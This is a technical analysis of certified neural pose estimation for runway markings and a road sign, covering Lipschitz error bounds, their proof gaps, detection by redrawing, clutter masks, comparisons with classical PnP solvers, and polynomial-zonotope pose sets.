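The runway filter can only restrict the estimates of an existing network. In their 2026 framework, Santa Cruz and colleagues train the estimator using the geometric generator g for targets made of polygons. The generator produces the training images, then the test images for a dense grid of poses. They use the largest error on the grid to derive an error bound for every pose in the region. This part of the framework assumes that the target is fully visible and that the image contains nothing else. Later stages handle detection and clutter.

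### Drawing a polygon with a network

The generator projects every corner of the target with the pinhole equations and then decides, for each pixel, whether it lies inside a projected polygon. A point is inside a convex polygon if it is on the same side of every edge. For an edge from corner a to corner b and a pixel q, the cross product

C = (b_x − a_x)(q_y − a_y) − (b_y − a_y)(q_x − a_x)

is positive on one side of the edge and negative on the other. Take a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The pixel (1, 1) gives the cross products 4, 8 and 4, so it is inside. The pixel (3, 3) gives 12, −8 and 12, so it is outside.

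To compare all the signs at once, the network adds up the absolute values of the cross products and compares the result with the absolute value of their sum. The two are equal only if no two cross products have opposite signs. For (1, 1) both are 16, while for (3, 3) they are 32 and 16. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, because |C| = max{C, 0} + max{−C, 0}. The 2022 runway generator used the same identity for pairs of numbers.

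In the paper's expanded formula for C, the constant term has the wrong sign, which would put (1, 1) outside the triangle. The code presumably uses the correct formula, since the generated images match a separate projection of the corners to within one pixel on average. Compared with real event-camera images of the physical sign, the corners were off by up to about 3 pixels at a resolution of 640 by 480.

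A final unit outputs 1 if the two sums are equal and 0 otherwise. This unit is a threshold, so the network produces binary images, whereas the 2022 network produced pixels of varying brightness.

Boolean operations then merge the polygons into one image. Each pixel is 0 or 1, so the union of two images is min{1, I₁ + I₂}, their intersection is max{0, I₁ + I₂ − 1}, and the negation of an image I is 1 − I. The designer lists the corners, the polygons and the rule for combining them in a text file, and these determine every parameter of the network. The slow-vehicle sign takes 2 polygons with 9 corners, and the runway markings, with their stripes and digits, take 19 polygons with 76 corners.

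By the paper's count, the absolute-value layer has 6.1 million units for the sign and 47.3 million for the runway at 640 by 480 pixels. That count includes only one sum per pixel, but the design requires a separate sum for each polygon, which raises the totals to 6.8 million and 58.4 million. The generator draws a sign image in 3.5 milliseconds and a runway image in 31 milliseconds.

Santa Cruz and colleagues concede that an ordinary renderer could draw the same images. They argue that the network form is useful because a single program with known operations and fixed parameters can produce the training data, the test grid, the sets of reachable images and the masks for removing clutter. This advantage is small for the error bound, because training and testing need only the images, which any correct renderer could supply. The known parameters could help calculate how fast the image changes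 with the pose, but Santa Cruz and colleagues set that rate to 1 in their experiments.

### From pose to image and back

An autoencoder network compresses an image into a short code, then reconstructs the image from the code. Santa Cruz and colleagues reverse the order. They choose a random pose ξ, use the generator to produce the image g(ξ), and use the estimator N to predict the pose from that image. Training adjusts N but not the generator to reduce the distance ‖ξ − N(g(ξ))‖. Because each image is generated from a known pose, every label is exact and training data is unlimited. An aircraft or car would need to run only the trained estimator.

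The test uses a regular grid of poses with spacing η. The generator draws an image for each pose, the estimator processes each image, and ε is the largest error. Unlike the poses in an ordinary test set, these cover the whole region at a known density. Bounding the error over the whole region also requires a limit on how much larger it can be between grid poses.

### Poses that share an image

Before stating the bound, Santa Cruz and colleagues assume what they call δ-identifiability, meaning that any two poses in the region that produce the same image are at most δ apart. They cannot assume that every pose produces a different image, because rounding gives some neighbouring poses identical images.

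Symmetry can violate the assumption. The sign is an equilateral triangle with its corners cut off, so it looks the same after a 120° rotation in its own plane. The pose region must therefore exclude these rotated orientations.

A designer can test the assumption by rendering an image at each grid pose and searching for duplicates. If two grid poses that are far apart share an image, the assumption is false. Finding no duplicates shows only that the grid poses can be told apart from one another, because the check doesn't cover the poses in between.

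The runway markings in the experiments show how this can matter. They are a miniature, 0.3 m by 0.1 m, and fill about 40 by 13 pixels when seen face-on from 4 m. The top edge is 6.58 pixels from the centre of the image when tilted 10° towards the camera, and 6.55 pixels when tilted 10° away. After rounding, the two images can be identical even though the orientations differ by 20°. Whether a particular grid contains such a pair depends on where the edges fall between pixels.

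Noise makes the requirement stricter. If the images of two distant poses differ in a single pixel, they pass the search for duplicates, but one wrong pixel can turn one image into the other. If up to n pixels can be wrong, the images of distant poses must differ in more than 2n pixels.

### The bound and its proof

Let L_g and L_N be the Lipschitz constants of the generator and the estimator. For every pose ξ in the region, the theorem states that

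‖ξ − N(g(ξ))‖ ≤ (δ + η)(L_g L_N + 1) + ε.

The proof compares ξ with a grid pose ξ′ at a distance of at most η.

1. The estimate for ξ′ is within ε of ξ′, because the grid test measured the error there.
2. The images of ξ and ξ′ differ by at most L_g η, so the two estimates differ by at most L_N L_g η.
3. ξ and ξ′ themselves are at most η apart.

Adding the three distances gives η(L_g L_N + 1) + ε, which is the stated bound without δ. The published proof includes δ because it replaces ξ with any pose within δ of it, reasoning that such a pose can produce the same image. This reverses the identifiability assumption, which says that poses with the same image are close but allows close poses to have different images. The stated bound still holds because ξ itself is one of the poses considered, but it is larger than necessary.

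The theorem does not require identifiability. If two poses share an image, the estimator gives the same answer for both, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the distance between them. Any valid error bound B therefore implies that poses with the same image are at most 2B apart. If the region were badly chosen and included symmetric orientations, ε would be large.

For noisy images, the error bound has an extra term, L_N n̄, where n̄ is the maximum distance between the noisy image and the clean one. In a binary image, each wrong pixel adds 1 to the square of that distance, so n wrong pixels give n̄ = √n. With 100 wrong pixels, the extra term is 10 L_N.

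### The sign and the runway markings

Santa Cruz and colleagues trained one estimator for the sign and another for the miniature runway markings, which the camera views from 1.2 to 4 m away. The grids contain only poses from which the whole target is visible.

| | Slow-vehicle sign | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Grid poses | 1.58 million | 5.74 million |
| Estimator's constant L_N | 0.1651 | 0.3976 |
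| Generator's constant L_g | 1 | 1 |
| Largest position error on the grid | 375 mm | 1,963 mm |
| Bound on the position error | 434 mm | 2,033 mm |
| Largest rotation error on the grid | about 16.0° | about 24.5° |
| Bound on the rotation error | about 21.8° | 31.45° |

The approximate rotation figures are calculated from the published margins, which put the bound 36.5 per cent above the largest grid error for the sign and 28.6 per cent above it for the runway. All the bounds fit the formula if δ is zero and η is 50 mm for position and 5° for rotation. For the sign's position, 375 + 50 × 1.1651 gives 433 mm, which differs from the bound by a millimetre because the grid error is rounded.

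Most of each bound comes from the grid error. For the runway, the theorem adds only 70 mm to the estimator's 1,963 mm error on a noise-free image. That error is a worst case. In random samples from the grids, the median position error was only 57 mm for the sign and 128 mm for the runway.

At the near end of the runway's range, the bound is larger than the distance to the target. Always reporting the centre of the pose region, without using the image, would give a better guarantee, because no pose in the region is more than about 1,637 mm or 20° from the centre. The estimator's largest errors on the grid already exceed these figures. The 434 mm bound for the sign is somewhat informative, because the sign's visible poses span about 1,050 mm in depth, so a fixed guess could be wrong by at least 525 mm.

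At 4 m, one pixel of width corresponds to about 100 mm of distance. That is close to the median error in the runway result and about a twentieth of the largest error. The camera's resolution therefore does not explain the runway result, and the image contains enough information for a much smaller worst-case error, at least in position.

Santa Cruz and colleagues also examined 500,000 poses from each grid, and every error fell within the bound. This was guaranteed, because errors at grid poses cannot exceed ε and the bound is larger than ε. Testing the bound requires poses between the grid points.

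An earlier version of the paper did include such a test. In that version, the product L_g L_N was 6.45, the largest grid error was 0.84 and the bound was 0.91, all without stated units. Among one million random poses not used in training, the largest error was 0.826 according to one passage and 0.845 according to another, both below the bound. A random sample of six-dimensional poses can easily miss the worst one, but this result is better evidence for the bound than results on a sample from the grid.

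### Why the generator's constant cannot be 1

Step 2 of the proof requires a finite L_g, but a generator of binary images does not have one. The calculations in this part are not in the paper.

Two different binary images differ in at least one pixel, so the distance between them is at least 1. If L_g were finite, any two poses less than 1/L_g apart would produce the same image. In a connected pose region, any pose can be reached from any other in steps shorter than 1/L_g, so the whole region would produce a single image, and no estimator could use it to tell the poses apart.

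For the sign, the constant fails at several scales. From 1 m away, the sign is 190 pixels high, and a sideways movement of 1 mm shifts it by 0.53 pixels. A movement of 50 mm, one grid step, changes roughly 10,000 pixels along the sign's left and right sides, giving an image distance of about 100, but a constant of 1 per millimetre allows only 50. A movement of 1 mm changes about 200 pixels, giving a distance of 14 where the constant allows 1. At 0.01 mm, about two pixels change, and the distance is 1.4 where the constant allows 0.01.

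Finer pixels would not solve the problem, because the number of changed pixels is proportional to the movement and the image distance is the square root of that number. In *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005) found that for idealised images with sharp edges and unlimited resolution, the distance between two images grows at least in proportion to the square root of a small movement. They called this relation "non-Lipschitz". Describing the pose with different variables does not remove the effect. Averaging over real pixels would remove it, but the generator rounds each pixel to 0 or 1.

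The errors reported for the sign independently contradict L_g = 1. Two grid poses at opposite ends of the visible depth range are 1,050 mm apart. If L_g L_N were 0.1651, their estimates could differ by at most 173 mm, so their errors would add up to at least 877 mm and one would be at least 438 mm. But the largest error on the grid is 375 mm, which is possible only if the product is at least 0.29. If the estimator's constant of 0.1651 is correct, L_g must be at least 1.7.

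The estimator's constant has a similar problem if the units are millimetres and binary pixels. Two images of 640 by 480 pixels are never more than √307,200 ≈ 554 apart, so a constant of 0.1651 would limit the estimates to a range of 92 mm. But the estimates must cover at least 300 mm to keep every error within 375 mm over a depth range of 1,050 mm.

Undocumented scaling of the poses or images during training could explain the small values. For example, a network that outputs poses between −1 and 1 has a much smaller constant than one that outputs millimetres. But the generator's constant must then use the same scale. Dividing all poses by 1,000 makes L_N a thousand times smaller and L_g a thousand times larger, so their product stays the same. Scaling may therefore explain the value of 0.1651, but it cannot justify using 1 as the generator's constant in the product.

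The published bounds also treat position and rotation separately. The theorem uses one distance for the whole pose, but the position bound includes only the 50 mm between grid positions. A pose between grid points usually differs from its nearest grid pose in orientation too, which changes the image and therefore the position estimate. The position bound needs a term for this effect.

The errors measured at the grid poses remain valid, but the stated bound is unproven for the poses in between. None of this shows that any error exceeds 434 mm or 2,033 mm, and every error that Santa Cruz and colleagues sampled was within the bound.

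### Repairing the argument

The simplest repair replaces L_g with a count of pixels. Let m be the largest number of pixels that can change between a grid pose and any pose in the cell around it. The two images are then at most √m apart, and the proof gives

‖ξ − N(g(ξ))‖ ≤ L_N √m + η + ε.

This bound is finite because m cannot exceed the number of pixels. It covers position and rotation together if m accounts for every pose in a six-dimensional cell. Sampling cannot establish m, because the worst pose may lie between the samples. Ladner and colleagues compute an image that is guaranteed to contain the target from every pose in a box. Combining that image with the set of pixels that the target covers from every pose in the box would give a safe value for m.

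The repaired bound would probably be loose. Seen face-on, the miniature runway markings fit inside a rectangle of about 5,900 pixels at 1.2 m and about 530 at 4 m. The images from these two distances therefore differ by at most about 77 units of image distance, while the correct estimates differ by 2,800 mm, so an accurate estimator needs an L_N of at least 36 mm per unit. A cell in which 100 pixels can change then adds 360 mm to the bound, and 100 pixels made wrong by noise add the same amount.

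A network verifier could avoid part of this looseness by checking the estimator separately on the images from each cell, rather than applying the estimator's maximum sensitivity everywhere. Serrano and colleagues divided their region this way for a learned generator, with a small network and only two state variables. Applying the method to millions of six-dimensional cells would take far more computation.

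The generator could instead produce grey pixels, each equal to the fraction of the pixel that the target covers. The image then changes gradually and has a finite Lipschitz constant. For the sign at 1 m, a sideways movement of 1 mm changes the grey image by up to about 10, so L_g would be at least of this order per millimetre. The camera's binary image would then count as a noisy version of the grey one. The sign's outline passes through roughly 800 pixels, and rounding changes each by at most 0.5, which adds a distance of up to 14.

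Wakin and colleagues use stronger smoothing, which blurs the whole image so that it changes smoothly with the pose. Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2011), in *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds*, object that such blurring discards fine detail. In pose estimation, that detail may be needed to distinguish one orientation from another. More blur gives a smaller L_g but makes poses harder to tell apart, so the amount of blur has to balance these two effects.

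### The cost of a small Lipschitz constant

Santa Cruz and colleagues point out that regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights during training, can reduce L_N. This makes the extra terms in the bound smaller, but it also limits how accurate the estimator can be. For a perfect estimator, moving the camera by 1 m changes the estimate by 1 m, so the product P = L_g L_N is at least 1. If P is below 1, the estimates span a shorter range than the true poses, and over a range of length D the error must be at least (1 − P)D/2 somewhere.

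If the runway's product were 0.3976, this formula would give an error of at least 843 mm over the depth range of 2,800 mm, even with ideal training. The measured error is more than twice that, so the formula does not explain all of it. It also does not show how much of the error comes from regularisation, because the true product is unknown.

Another difficulty is that a network's exact Lipschitz constant is generally intractable to compute, as Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants, which is a valid upper limit but can be far too high. In one of their examples, the first layer computes max{1000x, 0}, and the second multiplies the result by −1000 and again replaces negative values with zero. The product of the two constants is a million, but the true constant is 0 because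 the output is always zero. In published comparisons, the product has exceeded tighter limits by factors ranging from a hundred to more than 10²⁰.

A designer who holds this product down during training may therefore restrict the network much more than the guarantee requires. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) makes a similar theoretical point, that limits based on products of layer norms shrink the class of available networks and make approximation harder. Better methods can give tighter limits. For a small digit-recognition network, Kuang and colleagues lowered the limit from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by rescaling the weights without changing the network's output. A more elaborate method reached 17.88 in almost five minutes. Santa Cruz and colleagues do not explain how they obtained 0.1651 and 0.3976, so it is unclear how much a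 better method would help their estimators.

A control experiment in *Neural-ESO* (2026) illustrates the trade-off. With the learned component's Lipschitz constant limited to 0.2, the mean tracking error was 2.73 cm, compared with 0.37 cm at a limit of 1. Raising the limit to 2 increased the error to 1.43 cm because the controller became too sensitive to noise. Under conditions that differed from the training data, a limit of 0.5 worked best. The task differs from pose estimation, so the numbers do not apply here, but the loss of accuracy at the lowest limit has the same cause.

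A designer can instead allow a larger constant and make the grid finer. With a valid product of 1, a 50 mm grid adds 100 mm to ε, and a 25 mm grid adds 50 mm. But halving the spacing in all six dimensions multiplies the number of poses by 64. For the runway, that is 367 million images, which the generator would take about 130 days to produce at its reported speed.

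## The 2026 framework on cluttered scenes and against classical solvers

The trained estimator returns six numbers for every image, even a blank one. A vehicle therefore needs a separate test of whether the target is in view, and in real scenes it must also distinguish the target from its surroundings. Santa Cruz and colleagues use the geometric generator for both tasks. They also compare the estimator with several geometric solvers that need no training.

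### Detection by redrawing

The detector draws the target again and compares the result with the camera image. It works in four steps.

1. The estimator computes a pose from the image.
2. The detector takes all poses in the region that lie within the certified error bound of this estimate, and covers them with a grid of spacing h.
3. The generator draws an image for each grid pose.
4. If a drawn image differs from the camera image by at most a threshold τ, the detector reports that the target is present. Otherwise it reports that the target is absent.

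For images without noise, τ is zero, so the match must be exact. According to the theorem, the detector is then sound, meaning that the target is there whenever the detector reports it, and complete, meaning that the detector reports the target whenever the image shows it from a pose in the region.

Soundness follows almost directly from the construction, because the target would produce exactly this image from the matching grid pose. But other objects can produce the same image, such as a half-size copy of the sign at half the distance. The detector would accept the copy and place it twice as far away as it is.

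The completeness proof starts from the error bound, which places the true pose inside the searched area. Some grid pose then lies within h of the true pose, so the images generated from these two poses differ by at most L_g h, where L_g is the generator's Lipschitz constant. Setting h below 1/L_g makes this difference less than 1. Different binary images are at least 1 apart, so the two images must be identical, and the detector finds its match.

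This argument leads to a false conclusion because it applies to any two poses less than 1/L_g apart. With L_g = 1 per millimetre, as in the paper's error bounds, moving the sign away by 0.9 mm could not change its image. Fifty-six such moves take the sign from 1 m to 1.05 m, so it would have to look the same at both distances, yet its height falls from 190 to 181 pixels. Repeating such moves across a connected region of poses would make every image in the region identical. Since the images do differ, the generator has no finite L_g, and no spacing h satisfies the theorem's condition.

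Exact matching still fails on a finer grid. With a spacing of 1 mm, the true pose can be 0.5 mm to the side of the nearest grid pose, which changes about 100 pixels of the sign's image at 1 m. The detector would then report that the sign is absent, as it would for nearly every pose between grid points. Such a grid is also far too large to draw, because with steps of 1 mm and 1°, the sign's pose region contains about 25 trillion poses, which would take the generator about 2,700 years.

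A working detector therefore needs a positive τ even for clean images. For noisy images, the paper sets τ to at least L_g h + n̄, where n̄ is the largest image distance that the noise can cause. According to Santa Cruz and colleagues, the detector then remains correct for noise up to n̄. But soundness also requires that no image without the target lies within τ of a drawn one.

The miniature runway shows how hard that condition can be to meet. From 4 m, the markings cover at most about 530 pixels, so a blank image is at most √530 ≈ 23 away from the image of the markings, and a detector with τ = 23 would find a runway in an empty picture. From 1.2 m, an offset of 25 mm along the runway's length, half a step on the 50 mm grid, shifts the markings by 11 pixels. For a solid rectangle of the same size, this changes about 1,000 pixels, a distance of 31, so the detector would need a τ of about 31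 to recognise the runway there. A separate threshold for each range of distances would ease this conflict, but a proof would still have to show that no image without the target comes within the threshold.

When a drawn image matches exactly, the match constrains the pose more tightly than the estimate that led to it. Under the identifiability assumption, poses with the same image are at most δ apart, so the matching grid pose is within δ of the true one, whereas the estimator's own bound for the sign is 434 mm. The detector uses the estimator only to shorten the search, so any other method of proposing a pose could replace it.

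### Masks from sampled images

In a cluttered scene, the whole camera image almost never matches a drawn one. The framework therefore masks the image separately for each cell of the pose region, as the 2023 runway filter does, and a separate detector examines each masked image.

To build a mask, the generator draws the target at a grid of poses in the cell and keeps every pixel that is 1 in at least one drawing. The paper again claims that the sample misses no image because h < 1/L_g. No such h exists, so a pose between two samples may put part of the target just outside the mask.

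This gap is much easier to close than the one in the completeness proof. The corner positions before rounding have a Lipschitz constant, so a designer can calculate how far the target's outline moves between samples and widen the mask accordingly. At 1 m, a sideways movement of 5 mm shifts the sign by 2.7 pixels. Four extra pixels would cover both this movement and the rounding, but would let in a little more clutter.

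The pipeline tolerates clutter as long as it covers at most n̄² pixels inside the mask of the true cell. If no clutter falls inside the mask, the theorem guarantees a single pose within the error bound. If some does, up to this limit, the theorem guarantees a list of poses from different cells, at least one of which is within the larger bound for noisy images. On a real camera image, wrong pixels from the sensor also count toward the limit.

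These assumptions do not guarantee a single pose, because they limit the clutter in the true cell's mask but not in the other cells' masks. Suppose a second, identical warning sign stands further down the road. It may lie entirely outside the true cell's mask, so the clutter condition holds with zero pixels, and still appear on its own in another cell's mask. That cell's detector then reports a sign too, and the list has two entries. The proof relies on a lemma that all other cells reject the image, but the lemma covers only images that contain the target alone.

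The lemma also assumes that a target seen through the wrong cell's mask never looks like an image from that cell, a condition missing from the 2023 filter. Neighbouring cells cannot meet this condition, because poses just on either side of their border usually produce identical images. This does little harm, because both detectors receive the same masked image and the estimator returns the same pose for both.

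In practice, a system has to expect a list of possible poses. The theorem guarantees that the list contains a valid pose, but it does not identify which one is valid or limit how far apart the poses lie. The paper leaves the user to choose, for example by taking the closest detected object, but such a rule can discard the right pose. In their conclusion, Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest a better approach, intersecting the certified set of possible poses with a motion model's prediction. An aircraft that was 2 km from the runway a second ago cannot be 1 km from it now, so even a crude model would remove many false entries. They leave the analysis of such a filter to future work.

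### Twelve frames and the running time

The camera test uses the same setting as the test of the 2023 filter, with three free pose variables, 27 cells and 1,320 frames. The paper shows 12 of the frames, each with its masked version, estimated pose and error. It gives no detection rate for the whole recording and no results for scenes without a runway, so the rate of false detections is unknown.

According to the paper, the estimates stay within the certified bounds. However, positions in the tested region are at most 283 mm apart, and the runway estimator's bound from the experiments without clutter is 2,033 mm. If that bound applies here, any estimate inside the region would satisfy it.

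The published running times look fast enough for flight. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card, the estimator takes 4.18 ms for the sign and 4.24 ms for the runway to process all 27 masked images of a frame as one batch, and about 18 ms to process them one after another. Both methods fit within the 40 ms between frames at 25 frames per second.

But these times exclude the redrawing, which takes far longer. The generator draws one runway image in 31 ms. For an estimate at the centre of the runway's pose region, the certified error bound covers the entire region, whose 50 mm grid has 5.74 million poses. Drawing them all would take about two days.

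A vehicle could store the drawn images instead. At one bit per pixel, the runway grid would take up 220 GB and the sign grid 61 GB before compression, and the detectors would have to search these images for every frame. The paper says the detectors are designed offline but does not report how long the search takes. The 239 frames per second it reports is therefore the speed of the estimator, and the speed of the certified pipeline is unknown.

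### Solvers that work from matched points

The classical way to compute a pose is to match points. The perspective-n-point (PnP) problem is to find the rotation and translation that explain where n points with known positions on the target appear in the image. The remaining distance between the observed and predicted pixels is the reprojection error. Santa Cruz and colleagues compare their estimator with five pipelines built from the following methods.

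- P3P uses three points. The known distances between them and the angles between their lines of sight give equations for how far each point is from the camera. As OpenCV's *Perspective-n-Point (PnP) pose computation*, a page from the manual of a widely used vision library, explains, there can be up to four solutions, and a fourth point selects one.
- EPnP writes every point as a weighted average of a few control points and solves for the positions of these control points relative to the camera.
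- Infinitesimal plane-based pose estimation (IPPE), which Collins and Bartoli published in 2014, works only for flat targets. It first computes the homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that maps the target's plane to the image, and then derives the pose from the way this mapping behaves around one point. It returns two candidate poses, and the user normally keeps the one with the lower reprojection error.
- RANSAC is an addition to such solvers. It computes poses from small random subsets of the points and keeps the pose that agrees with the most points, so a few wrong matches do little harm.
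- Homography decomposition reads the pose directly from the entries of the matrix.

Engineers still use these solvers. *Spacecraft Fiducial Marker for Autonomous Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (2026) computes the pose of a docking marker with IPPE, and *Using Perspective-n-Point Algorithms for a Local Positioning System Based on LEDs* (2024) describes IPPE as suitable for real-time use on lightweight hardware. The docking system matches each detected corner to a position stored in a dictionary of markers. The warning sign and runway markings have no such system, so the comparison depends on code that Santa Cruz and colleagues wrote to find points in the binary image and match them to the target.

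### Results on the sign

The test covers 20,000 poses for the sign and 10,000 for the runway. The resolved rate is the share of poses for which a pipeline gives a usable estimate, and the medians and maxima include only those poses.

On the sign, the trained estimator resolves 100 per cent of the poses with a median position error of 57.3 mm. IPPE with RANSAC resolves 83.7 per cent with a median of 3.7 mm, but its rotation errors reach 66°. The four PnP pipelines resolve between 70.3 and 85.9 per cent.

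A median of 3.7 mm is close to the camera's limit, since a one-pixel change in the sign's height in the image corresponds to about 5 mm of distance at 1 m. The estimator's median is fifteen times larger. The comparison slightly favours IPPE because it excludes the poses IPPE fails to resolve, which may be the hardest. But even if these were also the estimator's worst poses, excluding them would only lower its median to what is now the 42nd percentile of its errors, which is unlikely to be close to 3.7 mm.

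The resolved rate favours the estimator because the estimator returns a pose whatever the image contains. A program that always reported the centre of the region would also have a resolved rate of 100 per cent. In a landing system, a missing estimate is often safer than a bad one, because the aircraft can rely on other sensors for that frame.

The estimator does have much smaller rotation errors on the sign, at most about 16° anywhere on the grid. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that the estimator's pose region excludes the sign's symmetric orientations by construction. A classical pipeline could use the same information by rejecting any pose outside the region.

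Symmetry may not be the main cause of the large errors. Confusing two symmetric orientations would rotate the sign by 120°, but the largest errors of the classical pipelines on the sign are between 66° and 82°. Collins and Bartoli describe a different ambiguity, in which the two candidate poses of a flat target are roughly mirror images along the line of sight. A sign tilted 33° one way could be estimated as tilted 33° the other way, an error of 66°. *Resolving Marker Pose Ambiguity by Robust Rotation Averaging with Clique Constraints* (2019) gives an example where the candidate with the lower reprojection error is the wrong one, and notes that this ambiguity occurs regularly in practice. The published maxima do not show which cause produced the errors.

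### Results on the runway

For the runway markings, Santa Cruz and colleagues tried two ways of finding points. HULL4 takes four points from the outline of the whole target. COMPONENTS takes the centre of each connected white patch and matches it to the centre of a stripe or digit in the model. The choice of method greatly affects the resolved rate.

| Solver | HULL4 | COMPONENTS |
|---|---|---|
| EPnP | 76.3% | 49.2% |
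| P3P | 72.2% | 54.7% |
| IPPE | 68.5% | 93.9% |
| IPPE with RANSAC | 72.2% | 89.4% |
| Homography | 0% | 0% |

The paper attributes the falls for EPnP and P3P to neighbouring stripes merging at long range. The median image has 12 separate patches where the model has 19, and a merged patch matches no single stripe. Merging cannot be the whole explanation, because IPPE uses the same patches and resolves 93.9 per cent of the poses. COMPONENTS also has a built-in bias, because the centre of a tilted stripe does not project exactly to the centre of its image.

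P3P and IPPE with RANSAC have the same rate under HULL4, which may not be a coincidence. According to a change to OpenCV's documentation, preserved in a Debian mailing-list archive, the library's RANSAC function uses P3P whenever it receives exactly four points. If the pipelines use this function, P3P was the main solver in both rows. With only four points, RANSAC also has almost no choice of which points to sample.

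On the runway with COMPONENTS, IPPE with RANSAC has median errors of 22.9 mm and 0.87°, while the estimator's median position error is 128 mm. The largest position error for IPPE with RANSAC is 1,419 mm, so classical solvers can also fail badly, and they provide no bound that would indicate this in advance.

The paper emphasises that the estimator has the lowest maximum rotation error on the runway, 17.83° compared with 21.50° to 31.88° for the classical pipelines. These figures come from a sample of 10,000 poses. Over its full grid of 5.74 million poses, the estimator's largest rotation error is about 24.5°, above the best classical figure in the sample. The classical maxima would probably also rise on the full grid, so the sample does not show which method has the smaller worst case.

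### The homography baseline

Homography decomposition resolves 11.4 per cent of the sign poses and none of the runway poses. Santa Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the method recovering translation only up to an unknown scale. The scale is unknown when a program compares two images of a plane of unknown size, but the size of these targets is known.

OpenCV's *Basic concepts of the homography explained with code* shows how to calculate the pose of a flat object of known size. Multiplying the homography by the inverse of the camera matrix K gives a matrix with columns λr₁, λr₂ and λT, where r₁ and r₂ are the first two columns of the rotation matrix, T is the translation and λ is the unknown scale. Since r₁ has length 1, the length of the first column is |λ|. If a flat sign directly faces the camera from 1 m away, the first column might be (0.002, 0, 0) and the third (0, 0, 2). Dividing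 the third column by 0.002 gives a distance of 1,000 mm.

The same tutorial also demonstrates the decomposition for two images, where the translation does lack a scale. The baseline probably used this version. If so, its failure is not evidence about homographies of known targets. A correct version would probably still do worse than IPPE, because planar PnP methods generally outperform homography decomposition on noisy data, according to *Insights into the robustness of control point configurations* (2018).

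### What the comparison leaves out

All the test images come from the generator that produced the estimator's training data, which helps the estimator. The classical pipelines also benefit, because the generated outlines have no noise or clutter. Real event-camera images contain wrong pixels, and their corners differ from the generator's by up to about 3 pixels. The test does not show which method these differences would harm more.

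The comparison also includes no modern learned estimator, so it does not measure how accurate an ordinary pose network would be on the same images, or how much accuracy the framework loses in exchange for its certificate. Training the same network without the penalty on its Lipschitz constant would be a simple way to measure part of that loss.

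## A certified set of poses computed without a trained estimator

In *Perception with Guarantees*, published in February 2026, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff keep the geometric model of the camera and the target but do not use a trained network. Their method takes an image and returns a set of poses guaranteed to contain the true pose, so the result is useful only if the set is small.

Offline, the method divides the pose region into boxes and computes which pixels the target could occupy when viewed from poses in each box. Online, it discards the boxes that do not fit the observed image and trims the rest. Earlier work also searched through boxes of poses. *Globally-Optimal Inlier Set Maximisation for Simultaneous Camera Pose and Feature Correspondence* (2017) finds the single best pose by bounding how well any pose in a box could match a set of points. Ladner and colleagues instead keep every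 pose that could have produced the image.

### Enclosing the images from a box of poses

In a box, each of the six pose variables equals a midpoint plus a radius times its own factor α, which ranges from −1 to 1. The method propagates these six factors through the camera equations to express the image position of every corner as a formula in them.

The appendix's example of an angle between 30° and 90° shows the first step. With θ = π/3 + (π/6)α, the straight line and margin for the sine, and a similar pair for the cosine, become

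sin θ = 0.8061 + 0.2540α + 0.0602β₁

cos θ = 0.4634 − 0.4399α + 0.0374β₂.

β₁ and β₂ stand for the margins and also lie between −1 and 1. The second formula alone allows a cosine between −0.01 and 0.94. But both formulas contain the same α, so the sine and cosine cannot reach their highest values together. A sine of 1 requires α to be at least 0.53, and the cosine is then at most 0.27. The sine and cosine pairs that satisfy both formulas cover about a quarter of the area that the separate ranges would.

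A rotation matrix contains products of sines and cosines. Multiplying the two formulas above produces the term −0.1117α², and three angles also produce mixed terms such as α₁α₂. A polynomial zonotope is a set that can include such terms. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, give this example in the plane:

(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁.

The set consists of all the points that this expression produces as each factor runs from −1 to 1. The dependent factors, α₁ and α₂, may appear in several terms and be raised to any whole-number power. An independent factor such as β₁ appears in only one term and usually represents an error. Powers and products of factors allow curved sets, which are useful because a corner of a rotating sign moves along an arc. Without them, the set would be an ordinary zonotope, which is always convex. The sparse format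 stores only the terms that occur. It needs one vector to represent one product of powers of 20 factors, for which an older format needed 30,045,015.

For each box, the method takes five steps.

1. Enclose the sine and cosine of all three angles.
2. Build the rotation matrix, rotate each corner of the target, add the translation and multiply by the camera matrix. These operations are additions and multiplications, which introduce little further error.
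3. Enclose 1/Z, where Z is the depth, and multiply by it. This gives each corner a region of the image in which it must lie.
4. Draw a convex outline around the corner regions of each polygon.
5. Mark every pixel that touches an outline.

The outlines are made of straight lines that touch the corner regions from about three directions per corner. A polynomial zonotope outline would be too complicated for step 5, because even the one around a square and a diamond has 33 nonlinear terms.

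The marked pixels include every pixel that the target occupies from any pose in the box. They could therefore also be used to mask out clutter, without the gaps between sampled poses that affect the masks of Santa Cruz and colleagues.

Replacing a function with a polynomial plus an error term is a technique from network verification. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) applies it to each neuron, using a quadratic polynomial. Ladner and colleagues start with the whole pose region and keep halving boxes until the error terms are small compared with the linear ones. In their experiments, the ratio of error terms to linear terms averages 18.6 per cent.

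### Trimming the boxes with an image

If an observed image has lit pixels outside a box's marked area, no pose in that box can have produced it, and the method discards the box. For noisy images, the test must tolerate as many stray pixels as the noise budget allows. The test cannot reject boxes of poses that are too close to the target, because their large marked areas also contain the target when it appears smaller. A further test therefore requires lit pixels in the region of every corner.

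The warning sign illustrates the trimming. Suppose the sign is face-on and centred at a distance of 0.9 to 1.1 m, so Z = 1000 + 100α in millimetres. Its top edge is 178 mm above the centre and appears 533 × 178/Z pixels from the centre of the image. A straight line plus an error term encloses this offset as

95.4 − 9.6α + 0.5β.

If the camera shows a top corner 100 pixels from the centre, the corner's exact offset is between 99.5 and 100.5 pixels, so α is between −0.58 and −0.38 and the distance is between 942 and 962 mm. This one measurement narrows the range of possible distances from 200 mm wide to 20 mm wide. The exact camera equation would give 945 to 954 mm.

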